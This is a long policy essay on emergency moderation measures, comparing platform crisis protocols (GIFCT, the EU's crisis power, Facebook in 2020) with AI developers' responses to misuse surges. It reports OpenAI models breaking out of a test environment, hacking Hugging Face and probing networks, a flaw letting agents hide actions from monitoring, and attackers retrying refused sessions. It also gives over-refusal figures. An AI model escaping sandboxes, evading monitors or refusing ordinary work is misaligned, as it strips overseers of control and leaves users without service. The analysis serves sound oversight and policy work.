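In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the commissioner asked the Federal Court of Australia to make X hide the posts from everyone in the world. Justice Kennett granted a temporary order but on 13 May refused to extend it. He accepted that the law aimed to keep the video from everybody in Australia and that only worldwide removal would do this completely. He thought X could readily have justified removing the posts voluntarily, but he found a powerful argument that the law did not require it, because requiring it would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order.

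This was an interim decision, and there was never a final one. The eSafety Commissioner dropped the court case and later settled a related tribunal case with X.

Because the regulator's power was limited, the Australian block had no effect in England. The teenager who killed three girls there, in Southport, in July 2024 searched X for this video six minutes before he left home, according to The Independent's *X boss explains why ‘horrific’ video viewed by Axel Rudakubana wasn’t removed*. An X executive told the public inquiry into the attack that removing the video would have been "tyrannical overreach". This confuses a government's decision with a company's. One government should be very reluctant to set rules for the whole world, but a company sets worldwide rules for its own service every day. Nobody knows whether removing the video would have changed anything that morning.

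### The objection to shared databases

Companies can spread one decision across much of the internet without a government order. In a 2020 essay, *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek objected to arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material without adequate outside oversight. She argued that a few large firms in effect set the rules for everyone, and that the public can't see how they decided or hold any one of them responsible. She accepted that companies sometimes need to cooperate, but wanted much more accountability when they do.

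GIFCT's hash database was one of her main examples. It held more than 300,000 hashes by July 2020, but outsiders could not inspect the material behind them. Sixteen civil society organisations wrote to GIFCT that month about the database's growing scope, the influence of governments and the lack of a remedy for mistakes.

GIFCT answers that it removes nothing, because each member applies its own rules to a match. It had also tied its definition of terrorist content to organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, and it now publishes a log of its activations. Members' freedom to apply their own rules is a good reply to the claim that GIFCT dictates what they remove. It is less convincing about small companies, which Human Rights Watch thought would probably delete every match automatically because they couldn't afford to review them. If a member hashes a journalist's footage by mistake,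 the journalist may have to appeal to several sites without being told that a shared hash caused the removals. When one company reverses a removal, it should therefore alert the others that received the hash. AI developers that share warnings about accounts would need the same rule.

### The EU's crisis power

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives the European Commission an emergency power over the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. The power applies in a crisis, which the law defines as exceptional events that seriously threaten people's health or security across the EU or in a significant part of it. The Commission can then require a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take proportionate measures to limit any contribution, and report on the results.

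Negotiators added the power in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, objected that the Commission could declare an emergency by itself, on a vague definition and without a firm time limit. The final law answers some of this:

- The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators.
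- Required actions must be strictly necessary and can last no more than three months. The Commission can extend them by up to three more on the board's recommendation.
- The company chooses the specific measures.
- The Commission has to publish its decision and report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

These are real safeguards, especially the time limit, but the definition is broad, and neither a court nor the Parliament has to approve the decision beforehand.

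The Commission issued no Article 36 decision in the first two years after the law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. When the war in Gaza began that October, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, instead wrote to Meta and other companies under the law's ordinary rules and told Meta to be "very vigilant". Thirty digital rights organisations disputed his reading of the law. His letters needed no recommendation from national regulators and had no expiry date, so officials can use informal pressure to avoid the limits that critics had won.

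### How an AI developer could overreach

Other people may notice when a platform removes a popular post, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. An AI developer can therefore make thousands of mistakes without any of them becoming public.

Mass account bans are the bluntest example. Staff trying to stop a fraud may close every account that resembles the fraudsters', including those of small businesses that send real invoices. These customers can lose their saved work and a tool their product depends on. A temporary limit on sending emails would often be enough until someone reviews the account. Developers could also copy Meta's decision to withhold strikes, so that an automatic emergency block doesn't count against a user later.

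Emergency restrictions can block ordinary work as well as dangerous requests. If a developer makes its classifier for poisons much stricter, a nurse who asks about an overdose may get no answer. The change may also be unnecessary if the people behind the surge in misuse are all using one recognisable trick.

Security defenders' requests look like those of attackers. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was doing defensive testing, and real testers say the same. If a developer stops accepting this explanation during a wave of attacks, it may cut off people trying to repair the weaknesses the attackers are using. The attackers can switch to an open-weight model, while a hospital's security staff may be allowed to use only one approved product. Identity checks help professionals who have already enrolled, but they do less for a volunteer who maintains free software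 or a researcher who tests the model's safeguards without the developer's invitation.

A surge also gives staff a reason to read private conversations they would normally leave alone. Some users told Human Rights Watch that they commented less after Instagram repeatedly removed or restricted what they wrote. Closer reading of conversations may similarly stop people from confiding in a chatbot, as may police referrals. Developers can reduce the intrusion by first using software to search for the attack pattern, showing reviewers only the matching passages without names, and ending the extra access on a fixed date.

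### Small error rates at a billion users

Anthropic has measured how often its filters block ordinary use. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested software that screens requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. It reduced the success rate of artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. An earlier version had refused far more harmless requests. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reported that a newer system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

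Some of these refusals were correct, but most were probably mistakes, because requests for help with such weapons are so rare. The table counts all of them as mistakes and uses a hypothetical service with a billion users. The rate in its last row is invented and represents a filter that staff introduce in a hurry.

| Conversations wrongly refused | Users affected after one conversation each | Users affected at least once in 20 conversations |
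|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 0.38% | 3.8 million | 73 million |
| 5% | 50 million | 642 million |

The last column assumes that mistakes are spread randomly across users. In practice, chemists, nurses and security researchers would get a large share of them, so fewer people would be affected but some would be refused repeatedly. Even with a low average error rate, a toxicologist could be unable to use the service for work. Developers should therefore measure errors separately for the professions a filter is most likely to affect.

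Wrongful bans are rarer but do more harm to each person. If a developer mistakenly banned 0.01% of a billion users, 100,000 people would lose their accounts. If the service also had 10,000 fraudsters and the ban caught 9,000 of them, about 92% of the banned users would be innocent. If all 100,000 innocent users appealed and each appeal took five minutes, 100 reviewers working eight hours a day would need more than ten days to review them. A developer should make these estimates before it bans anyone, and restrict the risky feature instead if the wait for appeals would be too long.

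## Ending emergency measures and reviewing them

By the time a danger has passed, the staff who imposed an emergency restriction are often busy with something else. A company can decide in advance how a measure will end, and it has three ways to do so:

- **On a date:** the measure lapses on a fixed day unless someone renews it. The EU's three-month limit on emergency orders to platforms works like this.
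- **On a condition:** the measure ends when something measurable happens, for example when attempted misuse stays below a certain level for three days.
- **By fresh decision:** the measure stays until someone looks at the current evidence and lifts it.

An expiry date is easy for outsiders to check, and it ends restrictions on legitimate users even if staff forget to lift them. However, the crisis may outlast the date, and abusers can wait for it to pass. A condition for lifting restrictions follows the danger more closely, provided that staff measure the right thing. Staff making a fresh decision can consider anything, including events nobody foresaw, but the restrictions may last indefinitely if nobody schedules a meeting to decide.

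A condition for ending an emergency measure may be met only because the measure is in place. If a company disables image editing, harmful edits fall to zero whether or not people still want to make them, so staff have to count attempts rather than successes. They can do this when a classifier blocks requests, because every attempt is recorded. Removing the edit button leaves no attempts to record, so staff may have to restore it for a few users to find out whether the danger has passed.

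### Facebook's measures after the 2020 election

Facebook withdrew many of its election measures in December 2020. The measure that favoured reliable news sources ended on 10 December, 27 days before Congress met on 6 January to certify the result and 41 days before the inauguration. On 19 December, Donald Trump called his supporters to Washington for 6 January and promised that it would be "wild".

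As the crowd broke into the Capitol, Facebook brought back some of its measures. It announced that it would automatically close comments in groups with a lot of hate speech or incitement, require more group administrators to approve posts in advance, and demote posts that its software rated as likely to break the rules. It did not restore the news-source measure until 13 January, a week after the attack.

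Facebook staff later wrote an internal review of the "Stop the Steal" movement, which BuzzFeed News published in April 2021. The reviewers concluded that the company had looked at each group and page separately and missed the movement they belonged to. Facebook could remove a group only after that group had broken enough rules by itself. Relying on each group's violations would also have made it hard to know when to end the emergency measures, because rule-breaking posts can become rarer while organisers plan their next event. The reviewers admitted that they had struggled at the time to tell an organised effort to discredit the election from users who were frightened or confused. Facebook said the document was one team's work and not a definitive account.

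Guy Rosen, the executive who had explained Facebook's failures after Christchurch, publicly defended the company that October. He wrote that Facebook had relied on signals from its own services and on regular contact with law enforcement, and had changed the measures when those signals changed. He said that the company had kept the measures it still needed in place into February, and that some were permanent, such as not recommending political groups. He rejected the claim that the withdrawals had caused the attack.

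He is right that nobody has shown this. Trump and several broadcasters were repeating the same false claims about the election at the time. But the timing of the withdrawal is hard to defend. The remaining danger was tied to known dates, so Facebook could have kept the measures against false election claims until after the inauguration, then extended them if necessary. It could have dropped others sooner, such as the blunt limit on live videos.

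### The argument for leaving measures on

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, accused the company of returning to its old settings after the 2020 US election because it put growth ahead of safety. Her argument applies to other companies too. A measure that reduces harm during an election probably also reduces harm months later, so a company that removes it has to explain why the extra harm is acceptable.

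Facebook replied in its note to employees that the measures were too blunt to keep. It compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood.

The two arguments can each be right about different measures. Suppose the invented email tool again handles 40,000 legitimate tasks an hour, while fraudsters attempt 2,000 tasks an hour during the surge and 20 an hour on an ordinary day. The middle columns show how many legitimate tasks each measure, used alone, blocks for each fraud it stops. The last column assumes that one fraud is as bad as 50 blocked legitimate tasks.

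| Measure | During the surge | On an ordinary day | Worth keeping while attempted frauds exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the tool off | 20 | 2,000 | 800 an hour |
| Limit how many emails an account can send | 1.25 | 125 | 50 an hour |
| Use the classifier for fake invoices | 0.1 | 10.5 | about 4 an hour |

The company should keep the classifier permanently and lift the other two. Haugen's argument is therefore strong for accurate measures but weak for blunt ones. Staff can also take a condition for ending each measure from the last column and write it down before the crisis.

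The classifier may not stay this good. Fraudsters will rewrite their invoices, and if it then catches only 10% of them instead of 95%, it will block 100 legitimate tasks for each fraud on an ordinary day. Honest customers' invoices change too. If a popular accounting program introduces a new invoice design, the classifier may start blocking invoices that use it. Even a "permanent" measure therefore needs a set date for measuring its errors again.

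Abusers also get more practice against a measure that is always on, so a company might reasonably keep a few restrictions in reserve for the next surge. On a social network, a mistake may keep voters from seeing a political argument, which is much harder to weigh against a stopped fraud than a delayed email is. I would not apply the ratio of 50 to one there.

Staff can also test a withdrawal by first lifting the sending limit for a random 5% of accounts. Initially, about 100 of the 2,000 attempted frauds an hour will come from those accounts. Fraudsters will then look for accounts without the limit, so the test will probably make the full withdrawal look more dangerous than it is. The company has to watch the test closely and be ready to end it within the hour.

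### How GIFCT closes an activation

GIFCT gave the same two reasons for ending its activations after the Buffalo attack and the Memphis shootings of September 2022: the time since the violence had ended, and members' reports of how often people were still trying to upload new versions. Upload attempts are a useful measure because they continue even when every upload is blocked. But GIFCT gave no threshold for either indicator, so in practice someone had to decide each case using the two as a guide. The Memphis activation lasted 18 hours, about eight hours less than the Buffalo one.

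Closing an activation changes fairly little, because members can still add hashes of the attacker's material to the database. The alert ends, but this more precise tool stays available, much like the classifier in the email example.

The response team then holds a debrief, which GIFCT (2022) calls an "essential, final step". The handbook by GIFCT's working group suggests up to three debriefs, one for the response team, one for the rest of the organisation and one with outsiders. The team should then tell participants what it will change. The handbook also recommends giving selected outside contacts a fuller account 24 to 36 hours after an incident.

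GIFCT announced the Memphis activation within 100 minutes but did not publish its closing summary until 12 December, 95 days after the activation ended. It acknowledged the delay and promised to be quicker in future. In the short summary, GIFCT reported that members had hashed about 50 visually distinct items, nearly all videos, and that the debrief had "identified improvements", which it did not describe. GIFCT also raised the difficult question of whether members should hash an attacker's footage when nobody has identified an extremist ideology behind the attack.

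The handbook's advice that accuracy matters more than speed is a good reason to wait before explaining what went wrong, but not to hold back a count of 50 items for three months.

### Restarting work after the AI pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's two pauses that year concerned model behaviour in research rather than misuse by customers, but they show how a developer decides it is safe to resume.

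OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

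When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, a condition an engineer can check. The largest planned training run was on hold until the company had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI did not state how much evidence it needed, so lifting that hold would require a new decision.

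OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. A developer that has switched off a feature during a misuse surge could likewise restore it first for hospitals and other customers who need it most.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to reach a public chatbot. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI would begin a new training run rather than restart the one involved. ChatGPT and the public API continued as normal. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

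Outsiders can't check a company's confidence, but OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted systems, and they found flaws that the company hadn't known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer that has repaired a filter after a misuse surge should likewise have people try to get past it before lifting other restrictions.

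However, OpenAI chose the test and judged the result itself. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when the findings came out in October.

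OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards a full safety case, which is a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's pause on new releases is more relevant to misuse by people. On 30 November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Two other measures in the essay end on a date instead. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

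Holding a model before release harms customers less than withdrawing it later, since nobody depends on it yet. But the pressure to end the hold grows each time a competitor releases something, so the company needs a definition of "improve" that it can't quietly relax. Anthropic has already measured two suitable quantities for its weapons filters: the share of jailbreaks that succeed and the share of ordinary requests that the filters refuse. It could set a limit for each and test the filters on attacks that their builders have never seen. It would also need a rule for restricting the model again, because users may find new ways around the filters a month after release.

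### How soon the public hears

In September 2026 OpenAI set deadlines for publishing incidents in which its models misbehave. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving other organisations | Longer |

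Any employee can flag a case, and an employee who is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

OpenAI had promised the disclosure framework after a controversy over another incident. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about that incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had seen the incident as a research finding rather than a security breach. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

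Six business days is fast, and the route for overruled employees might have helped in that case, but the incidents that matter most to outsiders are likely to be on the slowest track. The total delay also depends heavily on when the clock starts. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI published with the framework dated from October 2025, 11 months earlier. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, so the company may have noticed some of it long after it happened.

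The framework covers misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Even a wave of fraud with many victims would fall outside it if the model did what its users asked. The same tracks could work for misuse surges if the company published the times and numbers first, and described the method only after fixing the weakness and warning other developers.

### What a review should contain

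A useful review needs at least six items:

- **Time to detect:** from the first misuse to the first signal that staff noticed. They can usually establish the starting point only afterwards, from old records.
- **Time to activate:** from that signal to the formal decision to switch the protocol on.
- **Time to contain:** from activation until misuse is back near its usual level.
- **Misuse stopped:** an estimate, with an explanation of how staff reached it.
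- **Legitimate users affected:** how many people the measures restricted by mistake, including those who never appealed.
- **Measures still in force:** each with its end date, its condition or the date of the next decision.

The table applies this list to the Buffalo debrief that GIFCT published in June 2022 and to OpenAI's August post about its first pause. In OpenAI's case, "misuse" here refers to unauthorised actions by its models.

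| Item | GIFCT on Buffalo | OpenAI on its first pause |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Missing | Missing |
| Time to activate | Partial: the time of activation, but not of the attack or the first alert | Partial: "immediately following" the incident |
| Time to contain | Partial: the closing time | Missing |
| Misuse stopped | Partial: about 870 distinct items hashed | Missing |
| Legitimate users affected | Missing | Partial: "great cost and delays" to research |
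| Measures still in force | Yes: members can still add hashes | Yes, in detail, though without end dates |

The Buffalo debrief does not include the number of news reports or other legitimate posts that members removed because of a match. GIFCT would have to ask its members for that number.

The most serious omission from OpenAI's post is how long detection took. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were behind the hack, and that it found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. The August post includes a good deal about the new monitoring but not how badly the old monitoring had failed. But the post mainly announced new safeguards, and OpenAI had promised a technical report.

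According to Qianlong, OpenAI disclosed that in the September incident its monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Other developers can compare their own systems with figures like these.

Some figures take months to establish. By late October, a wider review of its models' activity had led OpenAI to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A company should therefore publish a first review within days, mark the missing figures as unknown, and give a date for the next version.

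## Does the platform model transfer to AI? The argument premise by premise

A developer could copy the platforms' triggers, debriefs and expiry dates and still gain little, because misuse of an AI model may be too different from the spread of a video. The case for copying them depends on five premises:

1. The developer can see the surge while it unfolds.
2. It can cut off the harmful use.
3. It acts before most of the harm is done.
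4. What one developer learns helps the others.
5. The operator, meaning the company that runs the service, wants to act.

The premise about shared learning matters mainly for a joint scheme like GIFCT's. A developer's own protocol depends on the other four premises and will achieve very little if any of them is false.

Most of the harm platforms deal with is public, and much of it consists of copies of the same material. By contrast, people usually misuse chatbots in private, word their requests in different ways, and carry out the harm elsewhere. The Grok images were unusual because X published them, so that case resembles a platform emergency more than most AI misuse does.

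### Seeing the surge

A developer that runs its own model is better placed to detect misuse than Facebook was in 2019. Every request passes through the developer's systems, including requests from people who are still planning, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to report them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to find and ban 832 accounts that had broken its rules on cyberattacks.

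However, the developer sees requests but seldom sees the harm. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker whom the security company found inside a customer's network in May 2026. The attacker was using about a dozen AI agents, coordinated through a commercial coding assistant, to write malware and test it against three security products, and later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. This was plainly an attack when seen from the customer's network, but much of it may have looked like software development to the company behind the coding assistant, since honest programmers also write code, test it and save each version.

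A surge can also be spread across several companies. If 1,000 new attackers split evenly among ten developers' models, each developer gets only 100, which may be too few to notice.

Even a national agency can be late to announce a rise in attacks. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing far more weaknesses but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a marked rise, which it dated to September. Perhaps its staff had suspected this for some time and wanted to be sure.

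Developers can therefore see a surge if many people misuse one model in a recognisable way, as they did with Grok. When only the victims can see the pattern, developers depend on security companies and governments to report it to them.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The best reason to expect a crisis protocol to work for AI is that a developer can cut off harmful use by refusing requests, closing accounts or making other deployment corrections. The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is a hard test of this ability because many of the attackers didn't depend on any one developer.

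Many of them used Artex, a program that connects to a language model and directs it to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers. Security teams use similar programs to test their own defences. According to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026), Artex can turn any language model into a hacking tool. Its developer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026, and by August attackers were using it against organisations around the world.

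JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert about Artex that the FBI issued on 13 November. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as administrator rights, in under three hours. They needed little technical skill and could attack many targets at once. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

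The clearest figures come from Japan, where companies must report a personal data breach within three to five days of discovering it. The daily rates in the table are calculated from totals in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Breaches reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
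| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Reports became five times as frequent between September and early October. This is a surge, but attacks may not have risen as fast. One attack on a cloud company can lead dozens of its customers to file reports, and news of the first breaches probably made other companies check their systems. The regulator's figures also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, although Nippon.com says many are thought to have involved it. The widely repeated total of 260 million people affected since April counts many people more than once.

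In Britain, three NCSC officials wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with programs such as Artex, but the NCSC gave no numbers. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the officials' explanation that attackers combined these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models without the right to do so.

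On 5 December the FBI widened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). It said that attackers had been using Artex and similar programs since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), so this was misuse by people even though the attacks were largely automated.

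That autumn, a Microsoft outage, a halt to American air traffic and problems at several banks occurred within days of the FBI's first alert, but Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of them to the program.

### Where the developer's control ends

What a developer could have done about an attacker depends on how that person reached the model.

| Attacker's access to the model | Who can cut it off |
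|---|---|
| An account with the developer | The developer |
| Access bought from an illegal reseller | The developer, once it recognises the reseller's accounts |
| An open-weight model run by a hosting company | The hosting company |
| An open-weight model on the attacker's own machines | Nobody who supplied the model |

Nobody has published figures on how many attackers used each route. Two or three large developers could have ended much of the wave in a week if most attackers had accounts with them, but the NCSC's description makes that unlikely. Resellers can also replace accounts as developers close them, so developers may have to find the same customers repeatedly.

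Attackers didn't necessarily need the best models either. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that some groups used older open-weight models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refused, they started a new session and tried again. Johnson reports that in an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

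Artex's developer denied responsibility for other people's crimes and removed the program itself from GitHub in October, but copies and a paid version continued to circulate. A search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, according to ThreatRoundup. About 90% of them first appeared after the removal. This doesn't mean that the removal made matters worse, because some panels belonged to researchers and security teams, and the publicity probably attracted many of the new users. But the continued circulation shows how little one person can do to withdraw a program that others have already downloaded.

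A developer can cut off harmful use of a model it runs, but a determined user may then switch to another, so the premise fails for the wave as a whole. Developers shouldn't expect closing accounts to end the attacks. They should still close the accounts they find, because their newest models may help with attacks that older ones can't, and because an attacker who has to switch loses time.

### The victims' side

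Most of the response had to come from the organisations under attack. The NCSC's officials wrote that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and most organisations could still fix them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks were also "noisy", producing a lot of unusual traffic that made them easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future programs might be stealthier.

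Before the wave became public, several other specialists had similarly told Johnson that established controls could largely contain AI hacking (*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, 2026). They were talking mostly about agents that had escaped from developers' tests, but measures such as limiting permissions and watching for odd behaviour work against human attackers too.

The NCSC is probably right about each attack, but an organisation that has left a weakness open for years may not close it this month just because the danger has grown. Rushing to install fixes also seems to have contributed to some American outages, according to Johnson. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, one of the three NCSC officials, argued in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Kobie (2026), in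 *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, found that some security companies no longer had the capacity to take new customers, though others disagreed that there was a general shortage.

The reassurance also applies only to attacks that have already happened. A week after its first post, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for all organisations.

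The FBI's advice is closest to a crisis protocol. The bureau told organisations to set up their systems to cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review these steps afterwards. An organisation that waits for a manager's approval may lose control of its network before the manager reads the request. An attacked organisation is also better placed than the AI developer to take these steps, because it can block an attacker without knowing which model is involved.

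### A precaution before release

The developer of an open-weight model has its last real chance to limit misuse before anyone downloads the model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit misuse of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

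Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points). The released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, and somebody with suitable data could retrain a copy to recover some of what Moonshot had removed. The company still deserves credit for knowingly weakening an ability that security teams also wanted at the time. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought it unusual for a company to describe such a reduction so frankly when launching a model.

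Delaying the release of the weights may be as useful as the change in training. Moonshot first offered the model only through its own apps and API, and Maier reported that the company had promised the weights by 4 November. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could monitor how people used the model and still change it. A developer could make this interval a formal stage, with more monitoring and a rule to withhold the weights if misuse surges. The stage should probably last longer than the 11 days or so that Moonshot planned, since attackers took weeks to adopt Artex widely.

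### Acting in time

An AI developer may be able to act earlier than a platform, because people often ask for help before they do any harm. An intruder who wants to steal data has to find a weakness, break in, look around and copy the data, and may ask the model for help at every stage. If the developer closes the account halfway through, the intruder may never reach the data.

Three hours leave a developer very little time to interrupt an attack. If software takes an hour to flag the account and a reviewer takes two more to confirm the misuse, the attacker may already have administrator access. Some misuse needs only one answer, such as a convincing script for a telephone fraud, so the developer can't interrupt it at all.

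However, a surge can last much longer than a single attack. The autumn attacks continued for at least two months, so a measure that took a week to introduce would have been too late for the first victims but in time for most of the others. The Grok surge was shorter, so xAI needed to act within a day or two.

Acting late also prevents less harm for an AI developer than for a platform. Facebook could remove a copy of the Christchurch video a month after the attack and still spare the people who would have seen it next. If a developer waits a month to close the account of someone who used its model to steal data, it protects only that person's future victims, because closing the account doesn't recover the stolen data.

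So the premise is true of long surges and of short ones that the developer has prepared for, but it often fails for individual victims. The share of harm that a response prevents is roughly

*v* × *c* × *r*

where *v* is the share of the misuse that the developer can see, *c* is the share of this that it can stop, and *r* is the share of the harm still to come when it acts. These invented figures compare a public image tool with a wave of cyberattacks that use many models:

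| | *v* | *c* | *r* | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tool on one service | 100% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Cyberattacks through many models | 20% | 80% | 70% | 11% |

If half of the blocked attackers switch to an open-weight model and carry on, the 11% falls to under 6%. A faster response would hardly help, because even if the developer acted before any harm had occurred (*r* = 100%) and no attackers switched, it would prevent only 16% of the harm. The developer would prevent more by learning about misuse it can't see, or by helping other companies stop theirs.

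### Learning from other developers

Attackers who use the same program behave in similar ways, whichever model they connect to it. A developer that learns to recognise Artex's instructions can therefore help others recognise them, much as platforms share the hash of a video. The FBI has already shared evidence from the victims' side. Its December notice includes about 100 internet addresses and the word "artex", which the attackers' software sometimes uses to identify itself.

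These clues don't stay useful as long as hashes. An attacker can delete a word in seconds, and the FBI warned that an address may since have passed to an innocent user. Security analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly write new software for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers advanced cyberattacks, but the resellers and many companies that host open-weight models are outside it.

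Some of the FBI's signs should last longer because they follow from how the agents work. The agents decide very quickly, revise and retry failed requests at once, and immediately use any password they find. An attacker could slow an agent down to hide these signs, but would then lose much of the advantage of using it. Developers can look for the same behaviour in the requests that agents send to their models.

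One developer's findings therefore help the others if developers share information about attackers' methods and behaviour and update it often. The information is most valuable when it also reaches the victims, who can act on it even if the attacker uses a model that no developer controls.

### Wanting to act

Developers have good reasons to stop serious misuse. It can bring lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, and many of their employees care about the people it hurts. Moonshot weakened its model even though it couldn't charge anyone for the safer version.

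But developers don't always act on these reasons, as the Grok case showed. Misuse of an AI model often comes from a feature that sells well, and most of the victims aren't customers. Some suppliers gain directly from misuse, such as illegal resellers, who have no reason to turn away a paying hacker.

This is the least secure of the five premises because whether it holds depends on the company and the kind of harm. A company may react immediately to a request about nerve gas but slowly to sexualised pictures of strangers. If a company is unwilling to act, a regulator, a court or a large customer has to force it to.

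### Computer emergency teams, aviation and nuclear power

Other industries also have emergency procedures. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues considered nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity, which all rely on several layers of defence in case one fails. They thought AI developers could learn the most from cybersecurity.

**Computer emergency response teams** receive reports of attacks and software weaknesses, warn the people affected and coordinate repairs. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers. That team usually publishes a weakness 45 days after telling the software's maker, to give the maker time to fix it. The team can't order anyone to install the fix.

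This is a better model than GIFCT for sharing jailbreaks and attack methods, because they are dangerous to publish and somebody has to fix the flaws they exploit. It also reaches the victims. Ee and colleagues distinguish attacks on an AI model from attacks that use an AI model against somebody else, and they wanted a database of methods for each, with limits on public access. The comparison is weaker when the AI model works as designed. A fraudster who asks for a polite business letter hasn't exploited a flaw, and no fix would stop him without also stopping honest customers.

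**Aviation reporting** is a better model for learning from near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. It removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. People are more willing to report to NASA because it can't punish them, while the regulator keeps the power to ground aircraft.

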